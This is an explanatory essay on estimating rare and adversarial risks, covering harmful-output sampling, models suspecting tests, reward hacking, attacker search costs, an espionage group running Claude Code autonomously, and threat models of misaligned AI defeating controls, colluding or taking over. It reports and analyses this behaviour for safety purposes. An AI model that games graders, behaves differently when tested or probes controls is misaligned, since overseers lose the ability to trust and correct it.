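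Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a way to measure the risk from full answers with less computation. They first tested five models trained to refuse harmful requests on 313 plainly harmful ones from StrongREJECT, a public test set. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 answers to each request, it had responded harmfully at least once to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the best performer, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

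Ten thousand answers per request is far too many for routine testing, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They make an unsafe copy of the model by adjusting its internal activity, collect answers from the copy, and correct for the fact that it misbehaves more often:

estimated risk = (1/k) × sum of [P(answer from original) ÷ P(answer from copy)] × h

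There are k answers, and h is 1 if another AI model judges the answer harmful and 0 if not. Suppose the original gives a certain harmful answer 1 time in 10,000 and the copy gives it half the time. In 500 answers from the copy, about 250 will be harmful. Each is weighted by 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the original's actual rate. Five hundred answers from the original would probably have included no harmful ones.

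The estimates matched those from brute force but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Angell and colleagues also showed that a clean result for one wording of a request may not hold for another. They had another AI model reword each request 25 times, with no attempt at trickery. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the most effective rewording raised the chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 model would give a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%.

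They used the estimates from 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the worst results among the other 70%. The chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds a given level of risk is 1 − F^n, where F is the share of queries at or below that level. Garrabrant used the same formula for the largest of many random numbers. The forecasts were accurate, but this was an easier test than the earlier study's, because the second set was only a little over twice as large as the first and the random split probably put rewordings of the same request in both.

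### When the future differs from the sample

Both studies assume that future queries will come from the same distribution as the ones they sampled. They have to, because the fitted line and the share F describe a particular population of queries. If users start asking for different things, or give the model new tools, the next query may belong to a population that nobody has measured. Jones and colleagues say plainly that they did not study such shifts, and suggest small trial releases and continued monitoring to keep the sample up to date. (An attacker who deliberately chooses the worst queries would break the assumption altogether.)

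The second assumption behind the rule of three is that conditions stay the same. With language models, this can fail even when the queries are identical, because a model may respond differently if it recognises a test. In November 2026, Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, voiced suspicion more often than its other recent models that it was being tested, which made its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

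That sampling problem could be large. A model might never misbehave when it suspects a test, but do so once in 10,000 times when it doesn't. If it suspects 99% of tests, a million tests include only 10,000 in which it might misbehave, and there is a 37% chance that all of them come out clean. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of about 3,000 failures in a billion real uses. If the model never suspected a test in real use, it would fail about 100,000 times.

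Testers could partly correct for this by counting only the tests that the model did not suspect. With 10,000 of those, the rule allows up to 300,000 failures in a billion uses, which is alarming but covers the true figure. This correction works only if the model's suspicion shows in something testers can read. When a model voices suspicion, developers can learn less about real use from a clean set of tests than the number of tests suggests, but the suspicion is not evidence that the model would behave worse without it.

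### Failures that nobody notices

The remaining assumption, that somebody notices every failure, is false for computer intrusions. Web browsers accounted for less than 10% of the detected and disclosed zero-days that Charrier and colleagues counted in 2025, a historic low. Google's analysts credit better-protected browsers, but they also think attackers have become better at hiding, which may also have lowered the count by leaving more cases unseen.

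Better detection can raise a count. The count of zero-days in mobile operating systems rose from 9 in 2024 to 15 in 2025, partly because researchers recovered more complete chains of flaws from the attacks they found.

A company's record can also be clean because a breach has not yet been discovered. In the 2025 campaign against Oracle's business software, suspicious activity began by 10 July, but Google started tracking the extortion emails only in late September. A company could have been a victim for more than two months and still had a clean record.

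If observers notice a share d of failures, the rule of three becomes

p ≈ 3 / (n × d)

If only a tenth of failures are noticed, a million apparently clean runs are compatible with up to 30,000 failures in a billion, compared with 3,000 if every failure is noticed. If nobody can notice a failure, d, the share of failures noticed, is zero and the record sets no limit on the failure rate. In tests of AI systems, d depends on the judge, which is often another AI model. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could cause harm that the judge misses.

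If a catastrophe killed everyone, no one would be left to record it. This problem therefore remains for the worst events, even though a catastrophe would be hard to overlook.

### The anthropic shadow

No historian will ever find human extinction in the historical record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes people underestimate the risk of disasters that could have wiped them out. ("Anthropic" here just means "relating to humans". The argument has nothing to do with the company.)

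The simplest example from Ćirković and colleagues is a supervolcano that has a 50% chance of erupting in a given period and leaves humanity a 10% chance of survival if it does. Among 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have no eruption and keep their inhabitants, while people would survive on 50 of the 500 where the volcano erupts. Of the 550 planets that still have inhabitants, only 50, or about 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true chance was 50%, which is 5.5 times higher. This factor grows as the eruption gets deadlier, and it is infinite if nobody could survive one. They conclude that we should take no confidence from history about events that would certainly cause extinction.

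They apply the argument mainly to natural dangers such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. For example, geologists have found no recent crater from an enormous asteroid, but if one had hit recently, humans would not be here to find the crater. The bias is weaker where scientists have evidence besides Earth's past, such as telescope surveys of nearby asteroids.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but argues that it addresses the wrong question. The factor of 5.5 compares a known eruption rate with what survivors will typically see. People on Earth don't know the rate and have to infer it. They can use both the number of eruptions they find in their past and the fact that humanity survived for so long, which would have been very unlikely if deadly eruptions were common.

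Suppose humanity has lived through 11 periods and finds exactly one eruption. The observed frequency is 1 in 11, but under the shadow argument the true chance could still be 1 in 2.

| | If the true chance is 1 in 2 | If the true chance is 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Chance that survivors find exactly one eruption | 39% | 9.9% |
| Chance of both | 0.05% | 3.9% |

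The second row alone favours the higher rate by about four to one, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues noticed. But survival favours the lower rate by about 280 to one, so the combined evidence favours the lower rate by about 72 to one. This is exactly the ratio we would get if eruptions were harmless, because the 10% survival chance multiplies both columns equally and cancels out. Thomas compares leaving out the evidence from survival to base-rate neglect, as when a doctor considers a test result but ignores how common the disease is.

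A defender of the anthropic shadow could reply that survival shouldn't count as evidence, because nobody could have observed anything else. Thomas answers with an example. Jack lives on Earth, and Jill lives on Mars, where there are no supervolcanoes. If an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, Jill would have been alive to observe it, so she can clearly treat their survival as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack knows the same facts about Earth's history, plus the fact that he is Jack, and it is hard to see how that extra fact could be evidence about volcanoes.

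This reply seems right to me, though it isn't beyond dispute.

It relies on a contested view of how people should reason from facts about who and where they are, as Thomas acknowledges. An earlier essay, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also found the ordinary method of estimating risk probably acceptable, but its writer saw a high chance of having missed something because so many capable people believe in anthropic shadow. Debate about this kind of reasoning continues. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) proposed a new framework for such problems and applied it to life elsewhere in the universe.

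If Thomas is right, the rule of three also applies to extinction. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, which suggests that the annual chance of extinction from natural causes is below 3 in 200,000, or about 1 in 67,000. That is reassuring about asteroids and volcanoes, which have threatened people throughout that time.

Advanced AI has only a short record. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and four years without an AI catastrophe rule out, at 95% confidence, only an annual risk above about 53%. (The 3/n approximation is too inaccurate for so short a record, so this figure uses the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/4).) Even that limit assumes that the systems of 2026 are no more dangerous than those of 2022. Almost everyone believes that the annual risk is far below 53%, but they need reasons other than the clean record to support that belief.

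## Does a determined adversary make past frequencies irrelevant?

A failure rate measured in ordinary use is an average over the inputs users happened to supply, and an attacker supplies different ones. Past frequencies are still of some use when somebody is searching for a way in, because real attackers run out of time and money, so worst-case planners go too far when they dismiss them entirely, as they sometimes do. But past frequencies are nearly useless when searching takes little time or money, and with AI, some kinds of searching now take very little of either.

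### What a search costs

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the possible paths into a system works. Someone who tries one path at random has a 0.01% chance of getting in. An attacker who can test 100,000 random paths into the same system, with the same flaws, has a 99.995% chance. This figure comes from the formula that Garrabrant used for random numbers, which here gives 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^100,000.

This assumes that tests cost nothing. If the attacker has $100,000 to spend and has to pay for each test, the result weakens quickly:

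| Cost per test | Tests the attacker can afford | Chance of finding a way in | Smallest prize worth searching for |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 100,000 | 99.995% | $10,000 |
| $10 | 10,000 | 63% | $100,000 |
| $100 | 1,000 | 9.5% | $1 million |
| $1,000 | 100 | 1% | $10 million |

The last column follows from Herley's profit condition. An attacker needs 10,000 tests on average, so at $1,000 a test, searching for a prize worth less than $10 million loses money on average. A thief would usually choose another target, but a government that badly wants one particular secret might search anyway.

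How much a partial repair helps also depends on the resources each test takes. If the defender closes half of the working paths, an attacker with 100,000 tests still gets in 99.3% of the time. For an attacker with 1,000 tests, the same repair nearly halves the chance of getting in, from 9.5% to 4.9%. To keep the first attacker's chance below 1%, the defender would have to close about 999 of every 1,000 working paths. Frequency-weighted security consists of partial repairs, so it is a reasonable policy against attackers who need a lot of resources for each attempt, but a poor one against attackers who need almost none.

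Detection also reduces the attacker's chance of success. If every failed test carries a 1 in 1,000 chance that the defender notices and permanently locks the attacker out, the attacker gets in before being locked out only about 9% of the time, however large the budget. But this protection disappears if the attacker can get a copy of the software and test it privately.

Anthropic's researchers searched in that way, for defensive purposes, when they tested Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answered ordinary internet connections. The run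 that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it, so the total for all the runs is a fairer measure of the cost.

Ordinary use would probably never have exposed this flaw. The faulty code ran only if one number was too low by one test and too high by another. A number about two billion away from the normal range meets both of these seemingly contradictory conditions, because the computer stores such values in a counter that wraps round like a car's odometer. Real traffic never contains such a number, but an attacker can send one. This is an example of an adversary selecting for weird states, a phrase from Yudkowsky's dialogue for MIRI.

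The model wasn't searching at random, either. It first rated each file in a program from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting bug, then started with the highest. If such guidance raises the share of working paths among those tested from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, then 1,000 tests achieve what previously took 100,000. A flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video, illustrates the difference. For 16 years it escaped tools that bombard the program with millions of random files, because triggering it took a single frame divided into 65,536 slices. Real videos use a handful. (Carlini and colleagues thought this one would be hard to turn into a working attack.)

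A single new model can also make past success rates out of date. Claude Opus 4.6 turned a set of known Firefox flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, a later model, succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Anyone who had used the Opus figure to estimate how soon attackers would exploit such flaws would have been badly wrong.

### When the attacker chooses the target

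Past frequencies work well for storms, because where a storm hits doesn't depend on which roofs are weakest. Terrorism researchers have spent years working out what changes when an attacker looks for the weakest target.

*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares two versions of a problem in which a defender has a limited budget to protect several sites, and each unit of spending reduces the damage at a site by a fixed amount. In the first version a site is hit at random (probabilistic risk), and in the second an adversary chooses the site (strategic risk). The defender should concentrate the money on the sites where it achieves most if the risk is probabilistic, but should spread it to reduce the damage at whichever site is most vulnerable if the risk is strategic.

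Suppose an incident would cost $100 million at site A, $80 million at site B and $60 million at site C. The defender has $6 million to spend on protection, and each $1 million spent at a site reduces the loss from an incident there by $10 million. In this example, 10% of past incidents struck A, 30% struck B and 60% struck C.

| How the defender spends the money | Remaining loss at A, B and C ($ million) | Average loss if chance picks the site | Loss if an attacker picks the site |
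|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on C | 100, 80, 0 | $34 million | $100 million |
| In proportion to past incidents | 94, 62, 24 | $42 million | $94 million |
| $4 million on A, $2 million on B | 60, 60, 60 | $60 million | $60 million |

Protecting C is clearly right if the next incident resembles past ones. But an attacker who can see the defences will go to A, where the defender has spent nothing. Dividing the money in proportion to past incidents is not the best plan in either column. Golany and colleagues likewise found that proportional allocation, a common practice, matched neither of their solutions.

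If chance picks the site, the last plan, which prepares for an attacker, loses $60 million on average instead of $34 million. It has a lower average loss than spending everything on C only when more than about 39% of incidents come from someone who has compared the sites. Past incidents are one of the few sources of evidence about that percentage, so they are useful even to a defender who accepts the whole theory.

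The same reasoning applies to defences in layers. *Modeling defensive resource allocation in multilayered systems* (2025) used data on school shootings and found that a defender facing probabilistic risk should invest more in the outer layers than the inner ones. Against a strategic attacker, the defender should divide resources so that the attacker has no reason to prefer one layer to another, much as all three sites in the last row of the table are equally attractive.

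An attacker may not rank targets by how much damage an attack would do to the defender. A saboteur might choose B because it is famous. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) studies a defender who does not know the attacker's preferences, facing an attacker who can observe the defences. Past attacks are informative here too, because attackers probably want a target they have repeatedly chosen.

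### How a risk estimate can mislead

After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security began to apply probabilistic risk assessment to terrorism. It estimated the risk as

risk = chance of an attack × chance that it succeeds × harm if it succeeds

Brown and Cox argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) that estimating terrorism risk by multiplying the chance of an attack, the chance that it succeeds, and the damage it would do can make a country less safe. Some models of AI misuse multiply nearly the same three quantities, but use the number of attempts instead of the chance of an attack, so the criticism matters for them too.

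One problem is that attackers can react to the estimate. Suppose analysts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who learns of the ranking might avoid the top two because the defender has prepared for them, and the bottom two because they look too difficult. The attacker then picks the third, and the ranking is wrong because the defender acted on it. A different attacker might try whatever the analysts considered most likely to succeed, in which case a random ranking would predict the attack as well as an expert one.

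Keeping the analysis secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker may still learn something the defender doesn't know. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attack has a 30% chance of success at port A and a 60% chance at port B. A successful attack on an undefended port would kill a million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 at either port.

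| Defence | Expected deaths if the attacker has to guess | Expected deaths if the attacker can find out whether B would work |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy protection at B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Light protection at both | 120,000 | 144,000 |

An attacker who has to guess will choose B, so the defender should protect B. An attacker who can investigate B first will switch to A in the 40% of cases where an attack on B would fail, so light protection at both ports is the better plan. The estimates of 30% and 60% are correct in both columns, but the best plan depends on how much the attacker can learn before acting.

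Brown and Cox describe the risk as lowest when the attacker can investigate both ports, since the attacker then gives up 28% of the time. This seems mistaken if the aim is to prevent successful attacks, because the chance of one is still 72%. That is the same as when the attacker can investigate only B, and higher than the 60% chance when the attacker has to guess. A defender who counted attempts would see fewer attacks and might wrongly conclude that the risk had fallen.

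Their most worrying example for users of breach statistics involves a large and accurate historical record. The figures are hypothetical:

| | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B succeeds nearly twice as often as A for both groups, but A's overall success rate is about four times B's, only because elite attackers mostly chose A. A defender who has only the bottom row would therefore strengthen the defences against A. If that drives elite attackers to B, more of their attacks will succeed. Collecting more cases in the same proportions would only make the defender more confident in this mistake.

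The example rests on 11 elite attempts at B, and it doesn't show how often real data mislead in this way. But any database that records the method of attack without the attacker's skill could hide such a reversal. Brown and Cox replied to a critic that asking analysts to allow for what terrorists know may not help, because analysts can't allow for facts they don't have.

They recommend listing every set of attack probabilities that fits the available information, then choosing the defence with the lowest worst-case expected loss across those sets. In the port example, that means lightly protecting both ports. They would also put less effort into guessing where terrorists will strike and more into helping infrastructure recover. A power company would ask whether losing a particular substation could black out a whole region, instead of how likely someone is to attack it.

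### Attackers have budgets and blind spots too

The strategic models can overestimate attackers. An attacker in these models sees every defence and compares every target without effort, but real attackers have limited information and other demands on their time. Zhuang and Bier (2007) point out that an attacker's decisions presumably depend on their resources and the other possible uses of those resources, as well as on how much they value each target.

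Brown and Cox's example is less troubling when the attacker can learn only a little. Suppose research changes the estimate for port B from 60% to either 40% or 80%, and the estimate for port A from 30% to either 25% or 35%. B remains the better target whatever the attacker discovers, so the ordinary analysis gives the right answer.

Attackers also have little reason to change methods that still work. CISA's public catalogue of exploited flaws shows criminals what federal agencies have been ordered to fix, which could prompt them to switch methods. But most of those flaws remain at least partly unfixed, so criminals can often keep using them. Past frequencies are therefore probably most reliable where defenders haven't acted on them.

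This reply is strongest for ordinary crime and weakest for an attacker who needs fewer and fewer resources for each attempt. AI can reduce the resources needed without changing the techniques, so a breach report could list the same techniques before and after a large change in risk.

### Familiar techniques in an unusual operation

In June 2026, Anthropic published *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a longer analysis of the misuse data it had shared with Verizon. The analysis covers 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches 13,873 observations of malicious activity to MITRE's catalogue, which groups attack techniques under 14 tactics. A tactic is the attacker's goal at a given stage, such as avoiding detection, and a technique is a way of achieving it.

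Most of these people wanted help with preparation. About 69% used Claude to develop tools, mainly malicious software. Only 54 of the 832 used it for lateral movement, or getting from one computer in a network to others. The most common techniques hardly changed over the year. A supporter of frequency weighting could be comfortable with these results.

Guru and colleagues scored each account from 0 to 100 based on the attacker's profile, how much the AI contributed to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. They added these parts instead of multiplying them so that someone who had built working malware but had no known victims would not score zero. The score therefore measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

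An espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries and received a risk score of 100. But it used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, about the same as dozens of medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts used more. The median account used 16 techniques. Across all accounts, the number of techniques had a correlation of only 0.27 with the risk score, so it accounted for about 7% of the variation in the score.

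GTG-1002 stood out because of how it combined fairly ordinary techniques. It connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to freely available hacking tools and let the agent run them. The agent explored networks, broke in, moved between machines and extracted data, deciding for itself what to do next. MITRE's catalogue had no entry for this kind of coordination, so an analyst who recorded only the techniques would have left it out.

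Other evidence from 2026 is consistent with this. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite security researchers, although the model had not found any entirely new class of vulnerability. The security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both noticed that it could chain several minor bugs into a serious attack. A defender who ranked those bugs individually would have given each one a low priority.

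Nearly all AI-assisted attackers use known techniques, but this doesn't show that their operations are equally familiar. In the search example, cutting the cost of a test from $100 to $1 raises the attacker's chance of success from 9.5% to almost 100%, even if every test uses a method that defenders have known for decades.

Anthropic's study has limits, some of which the company points out. Anthropic selected accounts for which it had enough detail, and it could not include attackers it never caught. It also designed the risk score, which gives points for the AI's contribution and so will rank a largely autonomous attack near the top. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second, but better detection may explain part of the increase. The conclusion about coordination relies heavily on one group. The contrast between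 GTG-1002's ordinary list of techniques and its real break-ins is more reliable because it does not depend on the score.

### Different reasons to assume the worst

In GTG-1002's operation, people chose the aims and the AI carried them out, but many arguments about AI catastrophe concern a system that would act against people for its own reasons. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, distinguishes several reasons for assuming the worst about such a system. Shlegeris had mixed up two of these reasons in an argument and wrote the essay after noticing the mistake.

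| Why assume the worst? | What matters about a dangerous flaw |
|---|---|
| Something is optimising against you | Whether it exists and the adversary can find it |
| Most of the available options are bad | How common it is |
| You want a solution that works in every situation | Whether the solution would still work if the flaw were there |
| Your work would make the most difference in a bad situation | How much your work would reduce the danger |

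Worst-case planners usually have the adversarial case in mind. If ten clever people check a misaligned AI's plans for hidden traps, the AI will probably find a trap that they miss. Even if only a tiny fraction of its possible plans are harmful, that doesn't protect them, because the AI is looking for those plans. Shlegeris adds that blocking only some of its strategies achieves very little, as in the search calculation, where closing half of the paths barely affected an attacker with 100,000 tests.

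Training a neural network by gradient descent, the usual procedure for improving its score, differs from facing an adversary because the procedure doesn't select for misaligned networks. If most of the networks it could produce are misaligned, the developers will probably get a misaligned one, but if half are aligned, they have an even chance of getting an aligned one. If only 1 in 10,000 were dangerous, a single training run would carry a 0.01% risk. But if 1 in 10,000 plans would defeat the controls on a misaligned AI, and the AI could test 100,000 plans, it would almost certainly find one that works.

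The remaining two reasons are not forecasts. A cryptographer may assume that an eavesdropper reads every message because a method that works under total surveillance will also work under partial surveillance. Likewise, AI researchers sometimes assume that they will have no tools for inspecting a model's internal workings, even though they may well expect to have them, because they want a method that does not depend on such tools.

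To work out where effort makes the most difference, Shlegeris supposes that humanity's chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve as alignment research progresses. The benefit of a small amount of extra progress is then proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of disaster. This is 0.25 when p is 50%, but about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%, so the same work does about 25 times as much good when p is 50%. People should therefore prepare for situations worse than they expect if they think disaster is unlikely, and better than they expect if they think it is likely. When someone studies a grim scenario for this reason, their choice is not evidence that the scenario is likely.

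Shlegeris also mentions cases where many unlikely things could go wrong. If there were 100 independent ways for a project to fail, each with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one failure would be 63%. Preventing as many as possible would be worthwhile, but each matters only in proportion to its probability.

The mere existence of a flaw is decisive only if an adversary is actively optimising against the defender and can find the flaw. A misaligned AI might have to risk exposure every time it tested a control, and then a small chance of detection per attempt would protect its developers a great deal. That protection would mostly disappear if the AI could work out privately which plans would fail, as an attacker can with a copy of the software.

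### Is training an adversary?

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks the security mindset is the wrong starting point for training AI systems to have good values. If a security product blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers study it and soon it may block almost none. But gradient descent doesn't search for the failures of a training method that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time, so Pope regards such a method as very close to a full solution. Users do try to trick chatbots into misbehaving, but then the adversary is the user, not the model.

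This seems right as a description of gradient descent, and it agrees with Shlegeris. Pope's critics mostly accept it too. Their main reply is that a training process can produce an adversary even if it isn't one itself. Pope acknowledges that a sufficiently bad failure would create a hostile AI, and concludes that developers should concentrate on not creating one. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how often training goes wrong. The critics believe that most combinations of training data and scoring rules would lead to a misaligned system, while Pope thinks the evidence from existing models is much more encouraging.

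Even a 99% success rate might not be enough if many developers relied on it. Over 100 independent training runs, the chance of at least one failure would be 63%. Pope suggests training several systems and having them check one another. This could help a lot if the systems failed in different ways, but much less if the same training method gave them the same fault.

Another reply is that training doesn't draw networks at random either. It strengthens whatever earns a high score, including behaviour the developers did not want. Suppose one in a million of a model's habits of reasoning involves working out what the grader wants, and each round of training doubles the odds of using that habit over the alternatives. After 20 rounds, the model would use it about half the time, even though nobody was trying to spread it.

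There is good evidence for this kind of selection. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns a high score without doing what the developers intended. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports findings that the gap between the score and what people want grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says that current systems routinely take shortcuts to score well, such as writing a test's expected answers directly into a program.

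It is harder to tell whether a model is pursuing a high score or has just picked up bad habits. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites an AI agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent had learned to run right rather than look for the coin, but the two goals produced the same behaviour until somebody moved the coin.

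Højmark and colleagues applied the same idea to OpenAI's o3. They took versions of the model from different stages of a training run without safety training, then trained them further on artificial documents to teach them that the grader's preferences differed from those of users or developers. Later versions followed the grader's preferences more often. *Physics of RL* offers a possible explanation. In its simple mathematical model, more varied training favours reward-seeking because reward-seeking is useful across many tasks, and enough variety can make it dominant even if it was very unlikely at the start.

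These results are evidence against the idea that a dangerous trait will stay rare because it began rare. They do not show that training favours every dangerous trait, since a trait spreads only if it raises the model's score or accompanies something that does. Seeking high scores is also far from planning to escape developers' control. Pope's 99% might be achievable if developers can stop rewarding the wrong behaviour. To know whether they have succeeded, they would have to measure how often training goes wrong, but a model that has learned to please its graders could do well on their tests even when its training has gone wrong.

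## Would one failure be enough, and would it be final?

Even if training sometimes produces a misaligned AI, a catastrophe does not necessarily follow. Another safeguard might stop the system, and if none did, people might still repair the damage. Warnings about AI often combine two claims, that a single flaw would be enough to cause a catastrophe and that nobody could undo it. Either can be true without the other. For example, one faulty update can wipe a company's computers, but its staff can restore them from backups. The extinction of a species is irreversible, but it usually takes many separate losses.

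### Layers that fail together

Engineers usually protect a dangerous system with several safeguards, so that an accident happens only if all of them fail at once. They call this defence in depth, and people often picture it as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where a hazard gets through only if the holes line up.

Take three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. The protection they give together depends on why they fail:

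| How the failures are related | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% |
| A shared cause disables all three 2% of the time, and other failures are independent | About 2% |
| They always fail together | 10% |

In the middle row each safeguard still fails 10% of the time overall, so someone who tested them one at a time would see no sign of the problem. As with the seven keys hidden on one disk, a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would leave the risk at about 2%. (The table also assumes that nobody is looking for a route through all three, which a determined adversary would be.)

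AI developers increasingly rely on defence in depth because no single method is dependable enough. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) asked whether the main methods share weaknesses. They chose seven techniques and seven conditions under which a technique might fail, then used the research literature to judge whether each condition threatened each technique. Of the 49 judgements, 27 were yes, 19 were no and three were unclear.

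| Technique | The idea | Conditions that could defeat it, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the model's answers, and training rewards the ones they prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers against written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue in front of a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
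| Representation engineering | Researchers adjust the internal activity linked to traits such as honesty | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the combined work | 2 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |

The first three techniques are the cheapest and fit the way companies already train models, but the same five conditions threaten all of them:

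- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models begin to deceive their developers early in training.
- Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- A model that learned to behave well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

The last of these conditions threatens every technique except Scientist AI. The other two are collusion between AI systems and developers' unwillingness to make the sacrifices that safety requires. Those sacrifices are the main obstacle to Scientist AI and iterated amplification, because both would probably produce less capable systems, and a company that used them could fall behind its competitors.

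Debate and representation engineering are a more promising pair, because dangerous behaviour in new situations is the only condition listed as a problem for both. But Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general model trained through debate.

They also argue that a fairly unreliable technique can be worth more than a better one if it fails for different reasons than the existing safeguard. If a developer's existing safeguard fails 10% of the time, adding a second that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first also fails, would leave a 5% chance that both fail. Adding one that fails 30% of the time, independently of the first, would leave a 3% chance.

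Dung and Mai describe their analysis as highly exploratory. Their judgements are mostly yes or no, and two techniques that could both fail under some condition would not necessarily fail together. Their table and text are inconsistent in places. For example, they mark deception and collusion as not applying to iterated amplification in the table but warn of both in the text, which would raise the technique's total from two failure conditions to four. They also left out monitoring, safety tests and government controls, some of which may well fail for different reasons. Their analysis is a good argument against treating three similar training methods as three independent layers, but it doesn't estimate how likely the methods are to fail together.

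### How many AI systems would have to fail?

If every layer of safeguards around one AI system failed, the rest of the world might still be able to resist it. Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, considers who would need to act for AI to disempower humanity. One AI agent might be able to do it alone, several might be able to do it only by cooperating, or many might seek power separately, over a short or long period, until humans had none left.

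One system's failure is enough only if that system could succeed alone. Carlsmith thinks people can and should try to prevent any AI from reaching that position, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to oppose it. But much of this strength would probably come from other AI systems, since stopping a superhuman hacker may require a superhuman defender. Those defenders might cooperate with the system they were supposed to restrain.

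If developers stopped AI systems from communicating secretly, the systems could still act separately for the same reason. A war could make seizing power attractive to many of them at once, or one system's open rebellion could prompt others to join. If the attempts came months apart, people would have more time to deal with each one.

A small calculation shows how much depends on the number of systems required. Ten AI agents each have a 1% chance of being willing to seize power:

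| | The agents' flaws are independent | All ten share the same flaw or none has it |
|---|---|---|
| One willing agent is enough | 9.6% | 1% |
| All ten must be willing | 1 in 10^20 | 1% |

A shared flaw lowers the risk when any one agent could succeed alone, because there are fewer separate chances for something to go wrong. It raises the risk enormously when the agents would have to act together to succeed. A company that uses ten copies of one model to guard each other should therefore assume a risk closer to 1% than to 1 in 10^20.

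### Mistakes that people can correct

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if any small number of an AI system's decisions matters little. Only the system's average behavior matters, over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. The system may do badly for a while when it encounters something unfamiliar, but developers can correct it before the harm accumulates.

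Christiano sets a target for how far such a system's total performance may fall short of an aligned system's. Leaving out a constant factor, the shortfall should be no more than

ρ × k × √T

Here ρ is the most harm a single decision can do, k is the number of decisions before a correction takes effect, and T is the total number of decisions. If an AI that approves refunds can lose at most $100 on each decision, and a correction takes effect after 100 decisions, the limit for a million decisions is $10 million, or $10 per decision. For 100 million decisions the limit is $100 million, or $1 per decision, so early mistakes matter less the longer the system runs.

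If a single decision could destroy the world economy, the same formula would set a limit too high to be useful. Excellent average performance would not be reassuring, because nobody could retrain the system after that decision.

Most of the breaches in Verizon's data are low-stakes for society, though not always for the victim, so past frequencies are a reasonable guide to them. Christiano does not expect advanced AI to be low-stakes in practice, but he assumes it is in order to isolate one part of the alignment problem and solve that first. Even in the low-stakes case, mathematicians have proved guarantees of this kind only for problems simpler than training a neural network, though Christiano expects something similar to hold there too.

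A system can still be harmful when the stakes are low. Even in a world where every major change took thousands of small steps, an AI could do great damage if people didn't understand the steps. The low-stakes assumption also requires that the AI cannot interfere with its own retraining, because small errors may become permanent if it can.

Permanent failures add up differently from repairable ones. With a 0.1% chance of ruin each year, the chance of ruin within a century is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%, and within a thousand years it is about 63%. A company with the same annual chance of a repairable $1 billion loss would lose $100 million per century on average and could carry on after each loss.

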